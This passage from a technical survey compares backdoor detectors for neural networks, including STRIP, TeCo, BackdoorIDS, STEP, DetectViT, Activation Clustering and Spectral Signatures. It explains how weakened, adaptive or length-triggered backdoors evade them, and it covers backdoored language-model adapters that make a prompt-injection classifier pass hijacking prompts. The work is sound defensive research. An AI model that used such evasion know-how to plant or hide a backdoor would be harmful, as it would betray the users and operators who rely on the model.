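The experiments in *T* combined a rotation with another geometric distortion. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data for a few epochs, long enough for the backdoor to form, and then computes the FCT of every training image. A large FCT is a sign that the image is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the trigger. The objects in the poisoned samples vary but the trigger hardly does, so the trigger dominates their features. Suppose a patched truck has the features (0, 9), close to the real birds. A rotation disables the patch, the network responds to the truck again, and the features move to (8, 1). The FCT is 8² + 8² = 128. A real bird that moves from (1, 8) to (2, 7) has an FCT of only 2. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-dimensional plot of real features, where the poisoned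 samples left their tight group after the transformation and landed near their original classes.

How far clean features move depends on how invariant the network is, so the method ranks the images instead of using a fixed distance cutoff. It treats the 20% of training images whose features move least as clean, the 5% whose features move most as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain. At the 10% poisoning rate used in the experiments, the clean and poisoned groups were almost pure in most cases. These percentages would have to change for a smaller attack. In the running example, the top 5% would contain 2,500 images, of which at most 75 could be poisoned.

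Chen and colleagues built two defences on this sorting. The first, D-ST, trains a network from scratch. It trains the encoder by contrastive learning, pulling together different images with the same label only if they are in the clean group. For all other images, it pulls together only copies of the same image. It then trains the classifier on the two groups as in the earlier SimCLR experiment.

Restricting the encoder to labels from the clean group was necessary. When the encoder used every label, the clean-label and sinusoidal attacks still had ASRs above 98%, even though the classifier had been trained away from the suspected samples. With D-ST, the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.2%, and the average clean accuracy was 91.7%.

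D-BR, the other defence, repairs the network that already contains the backdoor. It alternates between two kinds of epoch:

- **Unlearning** changes the weights so that the network becomes *less* likely to give the suspected poisoned samples their labels.
- **Relearning** trains the network normally on the images in the clean group.

Unlearning alone removed the backdoor but gradually damaged clean accuracy, while relearning alone left the backdoor almost intact. Alternating the two cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy only fell from 92.5% to 92.4%. Fine-tuning the network on a small set of clean images left an average ASR of 77%. ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons, had the lowest ASR of the five other repair methods, at 14%, but it lowered accuracy by more than seven points.

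Sorting quality mattered more than the repair procedure. When Chen and colleagues replaced FCT with the loss-based measure from DBD, the same repair failed against three of four attacks.

These results leave out some of the attacks most likely to behave differently. Chen and colleagues consider only attackers who poison the data. They exclude attacks in which the attacker controls training, such as WaNet and the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for every image. One of their eight attacks uses a sample-specific trigger, but it does not appear in the CIFAR-10 comparisons, possibly because they report results only for attacks with an ASR above 85% before the defence. The evidence for FCT on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mostly from triggers that look the same in every image.

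### Why the signs point in opposite directions

The four methods disagree about what a triggered input looks like.

| Method | Alteration | Sign of a trigger | What the defender needs | Extra passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blending in clean pictures | Predictions stay confident | Class probabilities, clean images | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplying pixel values | Label stays the same | Labels | 5 |
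| TeCo | 15 corruptions | Label changes at uneven severities | Labels | Up to 75 |
| FCT | Rotation and distortion | Features move far | Training data, latent representations | 1 |

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag inputs that are more stable than clean ones when altered, and FCT flags inputs that are less stable. TeCo flags inputs that are stable under some alterations and unstable under others.

All of these signs can be correct because each alteration has two breaking points. Let *a* be the severity at which an alteration stops the trigger from working, and *b* the severity at which it makes the object unrecognisable. The label of a triggered input changes at about *a*, and that of a clean input at about *b*. A detector that alters its inputs at severity *s* then faces one of three situations:

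- If *b* < *s* < *a*, clean inputs change and triggered inputs don't. STRIP and SCALE-UP work in this range.
- If *a* < *s* < *b*, triggered inputs change and clean inputs don't. FCT works in this range, except that it measures the change in the features.
- If *s* is below both or above both, clean and triggered inputs react alike, and the comparison reveals little.

Suppose that overlays disable the corner patch only at severity 5 but hide the truck at severity 2, while rotations disable the patch at severity 1 and hide the truck at severity 4. At severity 3, the patched truck keeps its label under the overlay and loses it under the rotation. A clean truck does the reverse. The results differ because *a* and *b* depend on the alteration. TeCo measures how much the severity at which the label changes varies between corruptions, and relies on *a* varying more than *b*.

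The experiments fit this account. In tests by Guo and colleagues, STRIP detected inputs with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.989, so patched inputs were more stable than clean ones under blending. Chen and colleagues found that patched inputs from the same dataset were less stable than clean ones under rotation.

Vision transformers show both directions even more clearly. *Patch processing* removes or rearranges the small squares into which such a network divides an image. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) reports that removing some squares sharply lowered the ASR of patch triggers but not clean accuracy. Shuffling the squares had the opposite effect with blended triggers, sharply lowering clean accuracy while the backdoor largely survived. Shuffling makes an object such as a truck hard to recognise, but a faint picture spread over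 the whole image evidently still works as a trigger.

How much alteration a backdoor withstands depends on the combination of trigger, type of alteration and network architecture. Patch backdoors in convolutional networks withstood removing squares from the input better than those in transformers did, so a detector that flags inputs whose predictions change when altered would work less well on convolutional networks.

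If a detector is wrong about whether triggered inputs are more or less stable than clean ones, it can rank clean inputs as more suspicious. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.283 against the input-aware attack. Reversing the rule would help against that attack but would make the detector fail on ordinary patches. An operator could flag both unusually stable and unusually unstable inputs, but flagging 1% of clean inputs at each end would double the false-alarm rate to 2%. It would also still miss triggers whose breaking point is close to the object's.

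Controlling where an image is altered can also help reveal a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) does this for networks that locate and name the objects in a scene. The method adds an ordinary object to the image and moves it around. On a clean image, the network detects the added object confidently in every position. If the image contains a trigger that makes the network miss objects, the confidence changes sharply as the added object moves through the area around the trigger, and detection returns to normal when the object covers the trigger completely.

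Trying more alterations or positions takes more time. *DetectViT* (2026) describes a detector that examines a transformer's attention without making altered copies. Most of the methods it was compared with make copies, and one of them took up to 4.29 seconds per input, more than 300 times as long as the detector.

### BackdoorIDS: watching for a sudden change

A detector can track an input as the damage to it increases, which avoids having to choose a single severity. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for pretrained vision encoders, including those in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. It uses only the encoder and the input, without clean images, class labels or training data.

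BackdoorIDS divides the image into a grid of 16 × 16 squares and masks them one at a time in random order. It computes the image's latent representation after every step and stops when three quarters of the squares are masked, because beyond that point the representations of even clean images change abruptly.

At first, the trigger should dominate a triggered input's representation, so masking parts of the truck hardly changes it. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the representation should jump to one based on what remains of the truck. A clean image has no trigger to cover, so its representation should drift more gradually. The triggered input is unusually stable below the breaking point *a* and changes suddenly at *a*, and the detector does not need to know *a* in advance.

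To recognise the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the distance between two representations as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It averages the distances between the first five representations and multiplies the average by a factor *s* to get a radius. The clustering method DBSCAN then groups representations that lie within this radius of one another, provided enough of them are close together. If the sequence forms more than one group, BackdoorIDS flags the input.

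The radius adapts to each image, so a jump of a given size is suspicious only if the first few representations are unusually close together. Suppose the first five are on average 0.002 apart for a triggered input and 0.02 apart for a clean one. With *s* = 5, the radii are 0.01 and 0.1. A later jump of 0.05 splits the triggered sequence into two groups but leaves the clean one in a single group. Huang and colleagues used *s* = 5 for smaller encoders trained from scratch and *s* = 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, whose clean representations change less at the start.

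The table gives their results. The trigger is a patch in every attack except BadVision, which blends an optimised pattern into the whole image.

| Attack | Encoder | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
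| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The same method catches both patches and an image-wide pattern, which supports looking for a transition. The low figure for Drupe is less worrying than it looks, because only 49% of the triggered inputs that BackdoorIDS missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught.

But the false alarms are a serious problem. In the test of the CLIP transformer, 2,500 of the 50,000 images carried the trigger. At the rates in the table, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 of these and 12,200 clean images, so only 16% of the images it flagged carried the trigger. If every rejected clean image counts as an error, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9%, while the ASR fell from almost 100% to 4.1%.

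With a coarser grid, the check flags fewer clean inputs but also misses more triggered ones. With 8 × 8 squares on the CLIP transformer, the share of clean inputs flagged fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, and the share of triggered inputs flagged fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. Larger squares are more likely to cover part of the trigger at the start, so some triggered inputs never show the calm phase. Processing the masked copies in parallel keeps the delay moderate. On LLaVA-1.5, the check took 3.2 seconds, while the model's ordinary response took 9.9 seconds.

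## When does the comparison with altered copies fail?

The comparison fails when an alteration affects triggered and clean inputs alike, which leaves the detector without a signal and its AUROC near 0.5. It also fails when the difference between the two is the reverse of the one the detector relies on, which pushes the AUROC far below 0.5. Researchers have produced both failures by changing the trigger, by weakening the backdoor, and by moving from photographs of single objects to speech, street scenes or text.

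### Triggers that do not survive the alteration

STRIP relies on a trigger still working when another picture is laid over the input. Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of trigger, and also used ShrinkPad and DeepSweep, the input transformations described earlier, as detectors. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trigger | STRIP | ShrinkPad | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
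| Patch varied during training | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.946 |
| Optimised faint pattern, clean-label | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.743 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.506 |
| Sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.729 |

STRIP separates patched inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, but does no better than chance on warped inputs and those with sample-specific triggers. The failure isn't limited to one dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.501 for the warp and 0.471 for the sample-specific trigger. An overlay changes the picture that a sample-specific trigger depends on, and a warp has no content of its own to show through the overlay. In both cases, the trigger probably stops working at about the same severity that makes the object unrecognisable, so the overlay affects triggered and clean inputs alike.

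ShrinkPad does poorly on the patch that the attacker varied during training, as it did when used as a defence. SCALE-UP scores above 0.9 on every trigger in the table except the optimised pattern, so a different alteration can recover a signal that blending destroys.

The same thing happens outside classification. Riaño, Abad and colleagues studied world models, learned simulators that a robot's controller uses to predict the results of its actions. In *When the World Lies* (2026), they blended each camera image with eight clean ones and measured how similar the controller's planned actions were across the blends. A red patch kept the actions nearly identical, and the detection AUROC was 1.00. A faint noise pattern over the whole image partly washed out in the blends, and the AUROC fell to 0.72.

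### Weak backdoors

A backdoor can also be too weak to show unusual stability. Most attacks in the literature have an ASR above 90%, and most detectors were tested on such attacks. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, point out that an attacker who controls training can choose a lower ASR. They weakened patch and blended backdoors after planting them, with little change in clean accuracy.

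STRIP detected the original backdoors but classed the weakened ones as clean. Triggered inputs to the strong backdoor had entropies close to zero, well below those of clean inputs. With the weak backdoor, the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlapped because the trigger soon stopped working as the perturbation grew. Three other defences, which look for backdoors in the model itself, also missed the weakened versions.

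A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who tests inputs on a copy of the network before using one. If one triggered input in ten works and the attacker tries 30 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The defender then has to recognise the input the attacker chose, and knowing how triggered inputs behave on average helps little.

This is also why a low overall AUROC can exaggerate the problem. Missing a triggered input does no harm if the input doesn't activate the backdoor. In the low-poisoning experiment described earlier, SCALE-UP had a higher AUROC on the triggered inputs that activated the backdoor than on triggered inputs overall. That backdoor was weak because the training set contained few poisoned samples, whereas Riaz and Yu deliberately reduced the network's response to the trigger. They found that the trigger quickly lost its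 effect under perturbation, which suggests that even the inputs that activated their backdoor might escape STRIP. A fair test would score the inputs that activate the backdoor separately.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that stays dormant until the developer makes the network "unlearn" certain training examples. Even once the backdoor was active, STRIP's entropies for clean and triggered inputs overlapped substantially on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, so a backdoor doesn't have to be dormant to evade STRIP.

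An attacker who controls training can also target one detector. Guo and colleagues trained a network to respond normally to brightened copies of triggered images, which removes the regularity that SCALE-UP measures. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a small amount of random noise sharply reduced this backdoor's ASR while hardly affecting that of the ordinary attack. A defender who tries both brightening and noise would therefore be harder to evade.

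### Speech

The clearest reversals come from audio. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a network that recognises which of 251 people is speaking. Seven backdoors were planted at a poisoning rate of 20%, with ASRs between 95.8% and 100%. The triggers ranged from an added tone to changes to the whole recording, such as the echo of a particular room or a different emotion in the voice. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors designed for images and of the paper's own detector, also called STEP.

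| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Background sound | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Change of spectrum | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Musical effect | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Room echo | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
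| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

For audio, STRIP mixes other people's speech into the input, and its results follow the same pattern as on images. It detects triggers that are added sounds almost perfectly but is much weaker on triggers that transform the speech itself.

SCALE-UP fails on many speech systems because their preprocessing cancels the change it makes to a recording. It turns up the volume, as it would brighten an image, but these systems adjust every recording to a standard level before processing it. Suppose a recording has the three values 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. Dividing by the largest value gives 0.25, −0.5 and 1. Doubling the volume first gives 0.2, −0.4 and 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 produces the same three numbers. Because the network receives identical inputs, the label never changes, every recording gets the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. When Wang and colleagues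 tested a speaker-verification system that did not normalise each recording, SCALE-UP's AUROC rose above 0.98, so the method can work on sound.

TeCo's signal reverses for six of the seven triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the corruptions, which damaged clean speech more than they damaged the triggers. TeCo flags inputs that some corruptions damage more than others, so it misses a trigger that withstands all of them.

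Reversing TeCo's ranking would raise its average AUROC from 0.23 to 0.77. But it would also lower the AUROC for the ultrasonic trigger from 0.85 to 0.15, so neither direction works for all seven attacks.

### Labels for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, which lets a self-driving car distinguish road, pedestrians and vehicles. A backdoor in such a network might cause it to label a car as road without changing the labels in the rest of the image.

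In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP and TeCo to this task and tested them on nine attacks. For STRIP, they computed the entropy of each pixel's prediction and combined the values into one score per image. STRIP's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.52, and it caught at most 11% of triggered images.

Averaging entropy over the whole image would explain this, because it dilutes a local change. Suppose the relabelled car covers 2% of the image and the trigger lowers the entropy of the car's pixels from 1 to 0. The image's average entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.98, and two ordinary street scenes can easily differ by more than that. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a local change in labels doesn't alter the image's overall statistics enough to detect.

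The adapted version of TeCo measured how much the predicted regions changed under 15 corruptions and flagged images with an unusually large change. With the most sensitive threshold, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. With the strictest threshold, it flagged no triggered images for any attack. This is a harsh test of TeCo, because the adapted score measures how much the predictions change instead of how unevenly they change across corruptions. A detector that scored each region separately might do better, as the moving-object test for object detectors did.

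### Language models

In text, harmless writing added to the prompt takes the place of an overlay. STRIP relies on the network's answer staying steady when the prompt contains a trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports the opposite in a small test. A LoRA adapter is a compact file of weight changes that adapts a language model to a particular task. The test's adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that recognises prompts written to hijack another AI system. The backdoored adapters made it classify such prompts as harmless when a trigger phrase was present.

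Lelle compared three clean adapters with three backdoored ones by adding harmless text to triggered prompts and averaging the entropy. The clean adapters scored between 0.088 and 0.263, and the backdoored ones between 0.479 and 0.528. STRIP uses low entropy as a sign of a backdoor, so it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, an AUROC of 0. The clean adapters identified the hijacking attempt with high confidence whatever text followed it. In the backdoored adapters, the trigger and the added text had competing effects on the answer, which made the output uncertain.

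Another statistic, the share of altered prompts that an adapter classified as harmless, perfectly separated the same six adapters. But using it requires guessing what the attacker wants, which is easy for a security filter with two possible answers and much harder for a network with hundreds of classes. The test also covered only six adapters, one task and one base model, and the statistic ranks whole adapters, not individual inputs.

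Entropy does shift in the usual direction in another language model. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in Gemma-3-4B that needs no special word and activates when the prompt has 90 or more tokens (words or parts of words). Their version of STRIP added about 60 tokens to each input. On inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored and clean models had similar entropies of 1.04 and 0.98. On inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the backdoored model's entropy was only 0.01, compared with 0.79 for the clean model.

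STRIP's apparent success on the longer inputs is misleading because STRIP itself can activate the backdoor by adding text. An input of 70 tokens is too short to activate it, but STRIP lengthened the input to about 130 tokens, which was enough. The resulting low entropy does show that the model has a backdoor, but a detector that judges individual inputs would flag harmless ones. Wen and colleagues add that if a backdoor activated only within a narrow range of lengths, the added text could push the input past that range and hide the signal again.

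Backdoored models had higher entropy than clean ones in Lelle's test but lower entropy in Wen and colleagues' test. The tests used different base models, tasks, triggers and added text, so it isn't clear which of these determines the direction of the difference. An operator can't assume that the direction found in one language model will hold in another.

### How a threshold hides the mistake

Researchers can easily recognise a lost or reversed signal because they know which inputs are triggered and can compute an AUROC. An operator usually has only clean inputs and a threshold. The threshold turns each score into a decision, which looks the same whether or not the signal works.

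Take TeCo and the room-echo trigger, where the AUROC is 0.048. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that TeCo flags 5% of clean recordings, and call the share of triggered recordings it catches *t*. The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates, and the detection rate can't fall as the detector flags more inputs. It is therefore at least *t* at every false-alarm rate from 5% to 100%, which gives

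AUROC ≥ 0.95 · *t*, so *t* ≤ 0.048/0.95, or about 5%.

TeCo raises the planned number of false alarms on clean recordings but misses at least 95% of the attacks. Loosening the threshold does not solve the problem. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, TeCo flagged about 96% of the clean recordings and missed about 96% of the triggered ones.

One-sided rules are common. *SpeechGuard* (2026), for example, which adapts STRIP to speech recognition, estimates an entropy threshold from clean recordings and treats any recording below it as poisoned. If a trigger raised the entropy, as in Lelle's adapters, this rule would accept the poisoned recording however high its entropy was.

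Clean calibration data can reveal a lost signal if the alteration has no effect at all. For example, SCALE-UP gives every clean recording the highest possible score when the audio is normalised. A threshold carried over from images would then flag every recording, and testing a handful of clean ones would reveal the mistake. Clean data can't show whether the signal is reversed, because its direction depends on how triggered inputs score.

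To find the direction of the signal, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. One way to get them is to train a test network for the same task, with the same preprocessing, and plant several kinds of backdoor in it. In the speech experiment, this would have shown that six triggers reversed TeCo's signal and one left it as expected, which is a good reason not to use TeCo there. The calibration covers only the kinds of trigger the defender thought to include. If the defender is renting the network, the test network may also behave differently from the rented one.

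A defender who has no triggered examples can still flag scores that are unusually high or low. This approach has the drawbacks described earlier, but it avoids treating an extreme score as proof of safety.

Clean calibration data also need to resemble the inputs the system will receive. The detector in *DetectViT* sets its thresholds three standard deviations above the average score of 64 or 128 clean images from any convenient dataset. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each threshold would flag less than 0.15% of clean inputs. On a CLIP model, the two thresholds together flagged 0.17% of clean inputs after calibration on 128 nature photographs, but 8.5% after calibration on 128 food photographs. On another network, calibration on 64 food photographs gave a false alarm rate of 20.3%.

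### Testing for both stability and fragility

STEP tests each recording in two ways because triggers can be either unusually robust or unusually fragile. It mixes in other speech at three strengths, with five random draws at each, and records how often the predicted label changes, which should reveal robust triggers. It also makes 11 milder changes, such as added noise, a different room echo or a slight change of speed. These leave the words and the speaker recognisable, so they should reveal fragile triggers.

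The defender collects the same measurements for clean recordings and trains an anomaly detector on each of the two sets. STEP then combines the two anomaly scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech:

weight of mixing score = (1/*v*ₘ) / (1/*v*ₘ + 1/*v*_d),

where *v*ₘ and *v*_d are the variances of the mixing and distortion scores. If they are 0.01 and 0.03, the mixing score gets a weight of 100/(100 + 33.3), or 0.75. STEP needs only predicted labels and clean recordings.

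The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. Mixing alone had an AUROC of 0.998 for the fixed tone but only 0.58 for the room echo. Mild distortion alone had 0.90 and 0.94, and the two together had 1.00 and 0.96. The results for mild distortion are more secure than the explanation for them. Wang and colleagues expect mild distortions to break the trigger and spare clean speech, but they explain TeCo's failure by saying its corruptions did the reverse. Both could be true of different distortions. We can't settle the question from the AUROC alone, because STEP's detectors learn only what is normal for clean speech.

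STEP worked well on other systems once it had new clean recordings to learn from. Its average AUROC was 0.98 on another speaker-recognition network, and 0.93 and 0.92 on two networks that recognise spoken commands. When the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with phones, STEP detected every one on which the attack succeeded. In the main test, when its two error rates were equal, it flagged 4.5% of clean recordings and missed 4.5% of triggered ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger robust enough to survive the distortions would stand out in the mixing test, but they leave adaptive attacks to future work. An obvious one to try would be a deliberately weakened backdoor.

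### Looking inside the network

Some detectors change the network instead of the input. IBD-PSC scales some of the network's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays consistent. PSBD makes a similar comparison by switching off random units. Input normalisation can't cancel either change, since both happen after it. But the defender needs access to the network. Both detectors also still treat unusual stability as the sign of a trigger, an assumption that a weakened backdoor could break. Wang and colleagues compared STEP only with detectors that don't need access to the network, so their results don't show how IBD-PSC would do on speech.

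A defence can also compare internal representations instead of final outputs. In the world-model experiment, Riaño and colleagues repeated the blending test on the encoder's outputs, and the AUROC for the faint noise pattern rose from 0.72 with planned actions to 1.00. The improvement depends on their attack giving every triggered image nearly the same representation. When they trained a variant whose representations look normal after blending, the AUROC fell to 0.49, and the attacker still took control in 96% of triggered episodes.

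DetectViT does not use altered copies. A vision transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every square of the image. On clean images, different heads tend to concentrate on different places, but a conspicuous patch draws most of them to the same place. The first score therefore measures how similar the heads' attention is. For an image with three squares, two heads that both have the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) have a cosine similarity of 1. If the second head has (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) instead, the similarity is 0.11. The second score is for blended triggers, which affect the heads unevenly, so it measures how much the heads differ in how widely they spread their attention.

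The table compares DetectViT with four detectors that do make altered copies. TrojViT attacks an image classifier and BadCLIP attacks CLIP, both with a patch. Each cell gives the share of triggered inputs flagged, then the share of clean inputs flagged.

| Detector | TrojViT | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 55.0% / 51.8% | 99.2% / 39.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 85.0% / 42.0% | 91.8% / 65.0% |
| Patch processing | 87.6% / 21.4% | 87.0% / 26.8% |
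| BackdoorIDS | 5.0% / 10.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% |
| DetectViT | 90.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.17% |

TeCo did little better than chance against TrojViT. BackdoorIDS failed against it because the attacker had placed the backdoor in the final classification layer, where it doesn't affect the representations that BackdoorIDS examines. TeCo, SCALE-UP and patch processing can't be used on a model that writes captions, because a caption has no class label to compare. DetectViT caught 96% of triggered inputs to such a model and flagged 3% of clean ones.

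The adaptive tests in *DetectViT* show that attackers can evade detection and still succeed some of the time. The paper describes its two signals as unavoidable because attackers who suppressed them also weakened their own attacks. On CLIP, suppressing both signals cut the share of triggered inputs detected from 100% to 0.3%, but the ASR also fell from almost 100% to 15%. On the captioning model, suppressing one signal reduced detection from 96% to zero and left an ASR of 35%, with almost no loss of caption quality. A backdoor that works a third of the time and is never detected may still be useful to an attacker who can try inputs in advance.

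### The cost of checking every input

Extra queries matter most to customers who pay for each prediction. In the speech experiment, SCALE-UP made 5 extra queries per recording, STRIP 10, TeCo 25 and STEP 26. A customer using STEP would pay for 27 predictions to get one checked answer. Processing the copies together limits the delay but doesn't reduce the bill.

The running times in *DetectViT* depend on more than the number of queries. The table gives the average seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The last column is for the captioning model, LLaVA-1.5.

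| Detector | Small classifier (BadViT) | Larger classifier (TrojViT) | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 2.51 | 4.29 | 1.84 | not applicable |
| Patch processing | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | not applicable |
| BackdoorIDS | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.35 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.070 | not applicable |
| DetectViT | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

TeCo normally makes 15 times as many altered copies as SCALE-UP, but it took between 27 and 164 times as long. Much of the difference comes from producing the corruptions, since blurring an image takes far more computation than multiplying its pixel values. DetectViT is fast because the network computes its attention weights anyway. The times in the table overstate how much time it adds, because they include a pass through the network that the system would normally make to answer the user.

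Delay is a bigger problem for a robot than for a photo service. With eight blends, the action-based test of Riaño and colleagues requires nine full rounds of planning at every control step, which they consider impractical in real time. Comparing encoder outputs takes much less computation because it needs no planning. But when a detector flags an input, a classifier can withhold its output, whereas a controller has to choose an action at every step, so it needs a safe fallback action even if the detector is right.

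## How do detectors find poisoned samples in a network's latent space?

Latent-space detectors look for training images whose latent representations differ from those of other images with the same label. Unlike FCT, they don't need altered copies of the images. They work well when the trigger shifts an image's features by more than clean images of the class differ from one another. Otherwise, the simpler detectors may delete only clean images and leave the backdoor in place.

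### Why poisoned samples stand apart

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two informal explanations. One is that the trigger's signal has to be very strong. If the visible truck in a patched image adds 5 to the network's "truck" score and 1 to its "bird" score, the patch must add more than 4 to the "bird" score to change the label. Real birds lack the patch's contribution, so the patched trucks differ from them in the features that carry it.

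The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, labelling any image that contains the patch as a bird. This shortcut is unrelated to the network's main task and doesn't require it to represent the poisoned samples like real birds.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that the network still has to tell the clean trucks in the training set apart from birds, and that a patched truck shares most of the clean trucks' features. In a plot of features from handwritten digits, the poisoned samples lay close to clean images of the digits they came from. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. The three digits were much less clearly separated, probably because the network never had to distinguish them.

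These are reasons to expect separation, but none of them guarantees it.

### Activation Clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. For each class, reduce the activations to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent patterns in the data.
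3. Split the class in two with 2-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

In the original tests, with 10% of each digit class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews, where the triggers were a sticker and a made-up signature, respectively.

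The last step is harder because 2-means also splits clean classes in two. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge the result. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. The new network should give most images in a clean group their original label, but it should classify most patched trucks as trucks. The test divides the number of images that receive their original label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. For the digit 0, the ratio was 0.01 for a poisoned group and 15 for a clean one. The drawback is the extra training.

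Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes almost no computation, but it requires an upper limit on the share of poisoned samples. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, although one split 30 to 70. A class of warning signs with 30% poisoned samples split 29 to 71, so group size alone could not have distinguished the two classes.

The third check uses the **silhouette score**, which measures how clearly two groups separate. For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

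*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score is the average over all images. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, then *s* = 0.6. The score can range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so no threshold classified all of them correctly.

After finding the poisoned samples, a defender can delete them and retrain the network, or correct their labels and continue training. Chen and colleagues took the second approach, which removed the backdoor from the digit network in 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

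### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image a score instead of splitting the class. They average the features of all images with the same label, subtract this average from each image's features, and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the centred features. The score is

score(*x*) = ( (features(*x*) − average) · *v* )².

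A group of poisoned samples far from the rest should stretch the data in its direction, so *v* should point roughly at the group. In one test, adding mislabelled cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

The defender removes the highest-scoring images from every class, because the target class is unknown, and then retrains. From each class, the defender removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples they think possible. In the running example, with a correct guess of 75, the method would delete about 112 images from each of the ten classes, or about 1,120 in all, at most 75 of them poisoned.

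Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

Here ε is the share of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the condition requires the two groups' averages to be at least 7.7σ apart. For the 75 patched trucks, which make up 1.5% of the images labelled "bird", the distance rises to about 20σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at shorter distances.

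Their main results on CIFAR-10 cover 16 attacks, each with 250 or 500 poisoned samples in the target class. The method removed every poisoned sample in nine of the attacks and left 57 in the worst case. Even in that case, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. A filter can therefore miss some poisoned samples and still prevent the backdoor, as long as too few remain to plant it.

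### How ordinary variation hides the poison

Suppose each image in a bird class has two features, and the class contains eight real birds, two at each of the four points (±1, ±1), and two patched trucks at (0, 5). The average of all ten is (0, 1). Subtracting it puts the birds at (±1, 0) and (±1, −2) and the trucks at (0, 4). The variance is 8/10 = 0.8 horizontally and (4 × 4 + 2 × 16)/10 = 4.8 vertically. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the top direction, which has the most variance, is vertical. An image's spectral score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, which is 0 or 4 for the birds and 16 for the trucks. Removing the three images with the highest scores deletes both trucks and one bird.

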